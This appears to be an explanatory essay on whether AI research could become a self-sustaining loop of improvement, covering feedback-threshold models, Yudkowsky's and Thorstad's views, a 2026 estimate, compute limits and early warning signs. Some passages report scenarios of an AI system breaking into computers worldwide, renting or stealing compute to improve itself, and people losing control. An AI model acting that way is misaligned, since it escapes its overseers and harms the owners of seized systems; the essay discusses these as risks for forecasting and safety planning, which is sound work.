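A slightly weaker discovery might bring much less. In Heuristica, another of Impagliazzo's worlds, problems in NP are easy on average but some hard cases remain, and how long a problem takes to solve can depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. The total time then triples with every problem, and after ten problems it is about 59,000 times as long as it took to think up the first.

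In a 2010 online discussion, Paul Christiano and a commenter called JoshuaZ disagreed about how much power such a method would give one person. Christiano thought that with a fast enough method for satisfiability, a smart person could probably come to dominate human society within a few weeks. JoshuaZ replied that people can't rewrite their own minds and have little natural use for fast answers to such problems. He was more worried about an AI system with the method, because it could break into computers all over the world and design better circuits for itself. He also thought a person would have to keep the method secret to get the full advantage from it.

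Christiano answered that the person could use the method to search for a short program with some desired behaviour, and then use that program to get more out of the method. JoshuaZ objected that no algorithm can decide general questions about what programs do. That is true, but the objection is weak here because a computer can easily check how a program behaves on a fixed set of tests within a fixed time.

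A more serious difficulty is that someone has to write the program that checks the answers. A computer can quickly test whether a password opens an account or a proof is valid, but not whether a drug is safe in people or a trading program will make money next year rather than on last year's prices. Christiano's person would probably gain enormous power over computer networks in those few weeks, but other kinds of power would take longer.

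Neither Christiano nor JoshuaZ expected this. Christiano put the chance that P = NP at around one in a million and offered a bet on it, while JoshuaZ put it at one or two per cent. Christiano later agreed that he had been overconfident, because most computer scientists might be wrong about the whole subject.

### Why the threshold is one

AI research is partly checkable in this sense, because a developer can measure whether a new method trains a model faster. Better models might therefore help produce still better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far beyond human intelligence could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

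Whether it follows depends on the strength of the feedback. Let A be the efficiency of training methods, and hold the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in A leads to a rise of E per cent in the amount of improvement researchers make each year, counting every route by which A affects research. Then

yearly improvement = c × A^E

growth rate = yearly improvement ÷ A = c × A^(E−1)

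where c is a constant. If E is 0.5, a tenfold rise in A cuts the growth rate to about a third of what it was. If E is exactly one, the growth rate stays the same. If E is 1.2, the growth rate becomes 1.6 times as high after each tenfold gain. This has the same form as Roodman's model of world output, with E equal to 1 + B.

Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration when E exceeds one. E has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors because the easiest discoveries come first. The second is the effect through AI, since more efficient training gives better models, which do more research. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the two parts together could still be less than one.

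Crossing the threshold wouldn't produce a jump straight away either. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year when E reaches 1.2, the next tenfold gain takes about ten months, the one after that six months and the third four months. If E stayed at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after a little over two years, but in practice E would fall at some point, perhaps quite early.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

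Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of timing with the first nuclear reactor that people built, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same multiplication from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. (The threshold is slightly different here, because anything above one gives steady exponential growth in a reactor but accelerating growth in the model of research.)

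In AI, new chip factories correspond to the delayed neutrons and software improvements to the immediate ones. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. If an AI system could keep reinvesting the hourly gain at the same rate, it would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI system to start with its own code and with computers it can rent or steal.

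Yudkowsky adds that farming, science and computers all made humanity more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge a brain or speed up its neurons. An AI system could make itself larger and faster, and could also redesign how it thinks. He thinks that improving the design of minds helps more than making them bigger or faster, which in turn helps more than adding more minds, since no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist.

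This is a good reason to think that AI has more ways to improve itself than people have had. But it doesn't give a value for E, because each of those ways could have diminishing returns. Yudkowsky describes a possible "intelligence fizzle", in which linear gains in performance require exponentially more computing. He calls his ranking of the returns informal and presents their size as an open problem.

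### Thorstad's doubts

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and the other four concern the growth itself.

Ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Transistor counts kept doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because companies added enough money and staff to offset an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is Amdahl's law again, since the parts that don't improve limit the gain for the whole. Chips also face physical limits, because the smallest transistors are only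 about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

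The point about linear gains depends partly on the scale. A steady rise in a chess rating keeps multiplying the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress looks exponential in odds. The argument that ideas get harder to find is stronger, but still inconclusive. If AI systems increase research effort faster than ideas become harder to find, progress still accelerates. E compares these two rates.

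Thorstad is also arguing against a runaway process lasting many cycles, which is much larger than a single tenfold gain. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, so his argument is much weaker against one sudden jump.

In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR also gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue the work, but they made only small contributions.

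### An estimate from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt so far to work out whether AI has crossed the threshold. They rearrange the condition so that three quantities multiplied together must exceed one:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the research effort gained from each extra point of AI capability
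- the capability gained from more efficient training

They assume that efficiency and research effort, meaning people and computing together, both triple each year, which makes the return to research one. They use 6.5 index points for the effect of efficiency on capability. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

One estimate of how close AI is to this threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about nine times.

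Even the 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over 16 points. Anthropic reported that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of its overall pace, which is also consistent with a loop below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold can still more than double the effect of outside investment. At 9 per cent per point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.6. Very roughly, a 10 per cent gain from hiring people or buying chips then leads to a further gain of 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent and so on, adding up to about 25 per cent. But progress slows if the investment stops growing.

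The result depends heavily on the return to research. If training efficiency is growing tenfold a year and research effort is still tripling, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, so the 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may also be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return again, so changing only one of the two rates is misleading.

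The gain per point also seems to be rising. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. In a summary for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in 2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

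### Limits set by compute

A company can copy an AI researcher in seconds, but not the chips the researcher needs to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other development work. If experiments are essential, a large number of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. The one attempt to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive.

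Training compute could also be a limit, especially if the best new methods work well only at large scale, as the transformer seems to. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because T is still 100. If T then rises to 1,000 as well, capability reaches one million. In a world like this, a tenfold jump in algorithms would stay hidden until someone built a bigger computer. But researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, they might look for a different kind of improvement.

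AI may also speed up only part of the work of making training efficient, in which case the remaining work limits the total gain (Amdahl's law). Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows when the improved part no longer matters much.

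More money would ease some of these limits, and companies can spend the revenue from better models on chips. That loop is slower, because data centres take time to build and people sometimes oppose them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

A narrow acceleration looks more likely than a broad one in the near term. AI systems can practise optimising code, proving theorems and playing games over and over because the results can be checked quickly. Progress on these tasks could become self-sustaining while work such as running a hospital improved only slowly. The acceleration could still spread, for instance if an AI system working on narrow tasks discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

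### How long would a lead last?

How many years of earlier progress a jump equals is a poor guide to how long its developer stays ahead. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. A technology is much easier to reproduce once others know it is possible, and spying also helps.

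AI companies have also tended to catch up quickly. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls about 20-fold a year. At that rate, a company with as much compute as the leader, but methods one-tenth as efficient, would reach the leader's current level in about nine months. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, catching up would take just over two years.

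If the leader's new models made research 1.8 times as fast, the leader would do about 16 months' worth of ordinary research in those nine months. Its lead would grow, at least until the rival's models began to speed up research too. If the loop were self-sustaining, a gap of a few months could grow into a very large difference in capability. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small technical advantage might then give one company or government far more power than anyone else.

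In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first such system makes its competitors irrelevant, perhaps within months or even days. That requires very high returns from software alone. If further progress needs new chips, rivals have time to respond, and the leader may have to sell access to its models to pay for the chips. Selling access makes copying easier, because other developers can train their own models on the answers. A leader that keeps its model secret protects its method better but gives up that income. A tenfold gain in training efficiency alone therefore seems more likely to give a lead of months or a few years than a permanent one. A self-sustaining loop of improvement could give a longer lead, but it would need more than a single gain.

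### Less warning and broken trends

Most planning for AI relies on extending recent trends. A company that expects a year to pass before its models can carry out a certain kind of attack might spend that year building defences. A 15-point jump on the index would eliminate that year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in capability leaves less time to add safeguards against AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control, which makes securing and monitoring them much more important.

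Tests would be less useful than usual because the UK's AI Security Institute and METR were already running short of difficult tasks in 2026. Writing and checking harder ones could take months.

Yudkowsky also doubts that past trends would hold once AI systems did the research, borrowing an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. In the United States, lower unemployment had accompanied higher inflation while the central bank was trying to keep inflation down. When the bank stopped restraining inflation in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. Similarly, a growth trend from years when people did all the research may not continue when they no longer do.

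Hanson prefers measurable trends to new theories about minds nobody has seen. He has a point, because the theories leave a lot of room for error. We also can't tell from Lucas's argument which way a trend will break, since AI researchers could speed it up or a chip shortage could slow it down. Extending the trend is still a sensible first guess, but it is a poor basis for a safety plan that fails if the guess is wrong by a year.

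### Christiano's growth test

In 2018 Christiano proposed using world economic output to distinguish a gradual transformation from a sudden one. The transformation is gradual if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and sudden if the one-year doubling comes first.

A four-year doubling means average growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. The latest doubling of world output took 19 years, so either would be extraordinary. Two invented histories show the difference:

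| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 100% |
| Sudden | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 100% |

In the gradual history, output more than doubles over the first four years, so people have some warning before the fifth. In the sudden one, it grows by only 18 per cent in those four years. A tenfold rise in output within a single year, starting from today's growth, would count as sudden. If output doubled every four years instead, a tenfold rise would take a little over 13 years and would count as gradual, even though output has never grown that fast.

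An advantage of the test is that it uses a very broad measure, which nobody chose to make a particular model look good. Christiano thought the gradual case more likely, because weaker AI systems would already be changing the economy before the strongest ones arrived. The test is less useful as a warning, because an AI system could become dangerous long before it affected economic statistics. Electricity, for example, took decades to affect factory output. Even a sudden jump in ability could look gradual by this test if businesses took years to adopt the new systems.

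### Signs in the first weeks

Economic data would arrive too late to show whether a new model was a general jump. These signs could appear within weeks of its release:

- Scores rise by at least a year's worth of progress on many unrelated tests that still have room for improvement. The comparison has to use the same harness and a similar amount of computing as before.
- The gains include work without a quick check, such as writing, legal advice or planning a project. If they appear only in maths, code and games, the jump is probably narrow.
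- The weakest abilities improve as well as the strongest. A model that still fails at one essential part of most jobs can't make those jobs ten times faster.
- The model does equally well on new tasks that people write after its training has ended, which makes it less likely that the developer prepared it for particular tests.
- People finish far more work with it in randomised trials. METR's pilot study compared two models on one research task over eight hours, and researchers could repeat it with twenty kinds of work.
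- Whole research projects take less time, including the experiments. At the estimated threshold, research productivity would rise by about 15 per cent for each extra point on the index, so a 15-point jump would make it roughly eight times as high.

The randomised trials would probably be the most convincing evidence, since they measure finished work and can cover many occupations. But they could miss part of a real jump, because people need time to learn what a new model can do. So wide gains on tests with no gain in the trials would be ambiguous at first. A huge gain in one kind of work and almost none in the other nineteen would be good evidence of a narrow jump.
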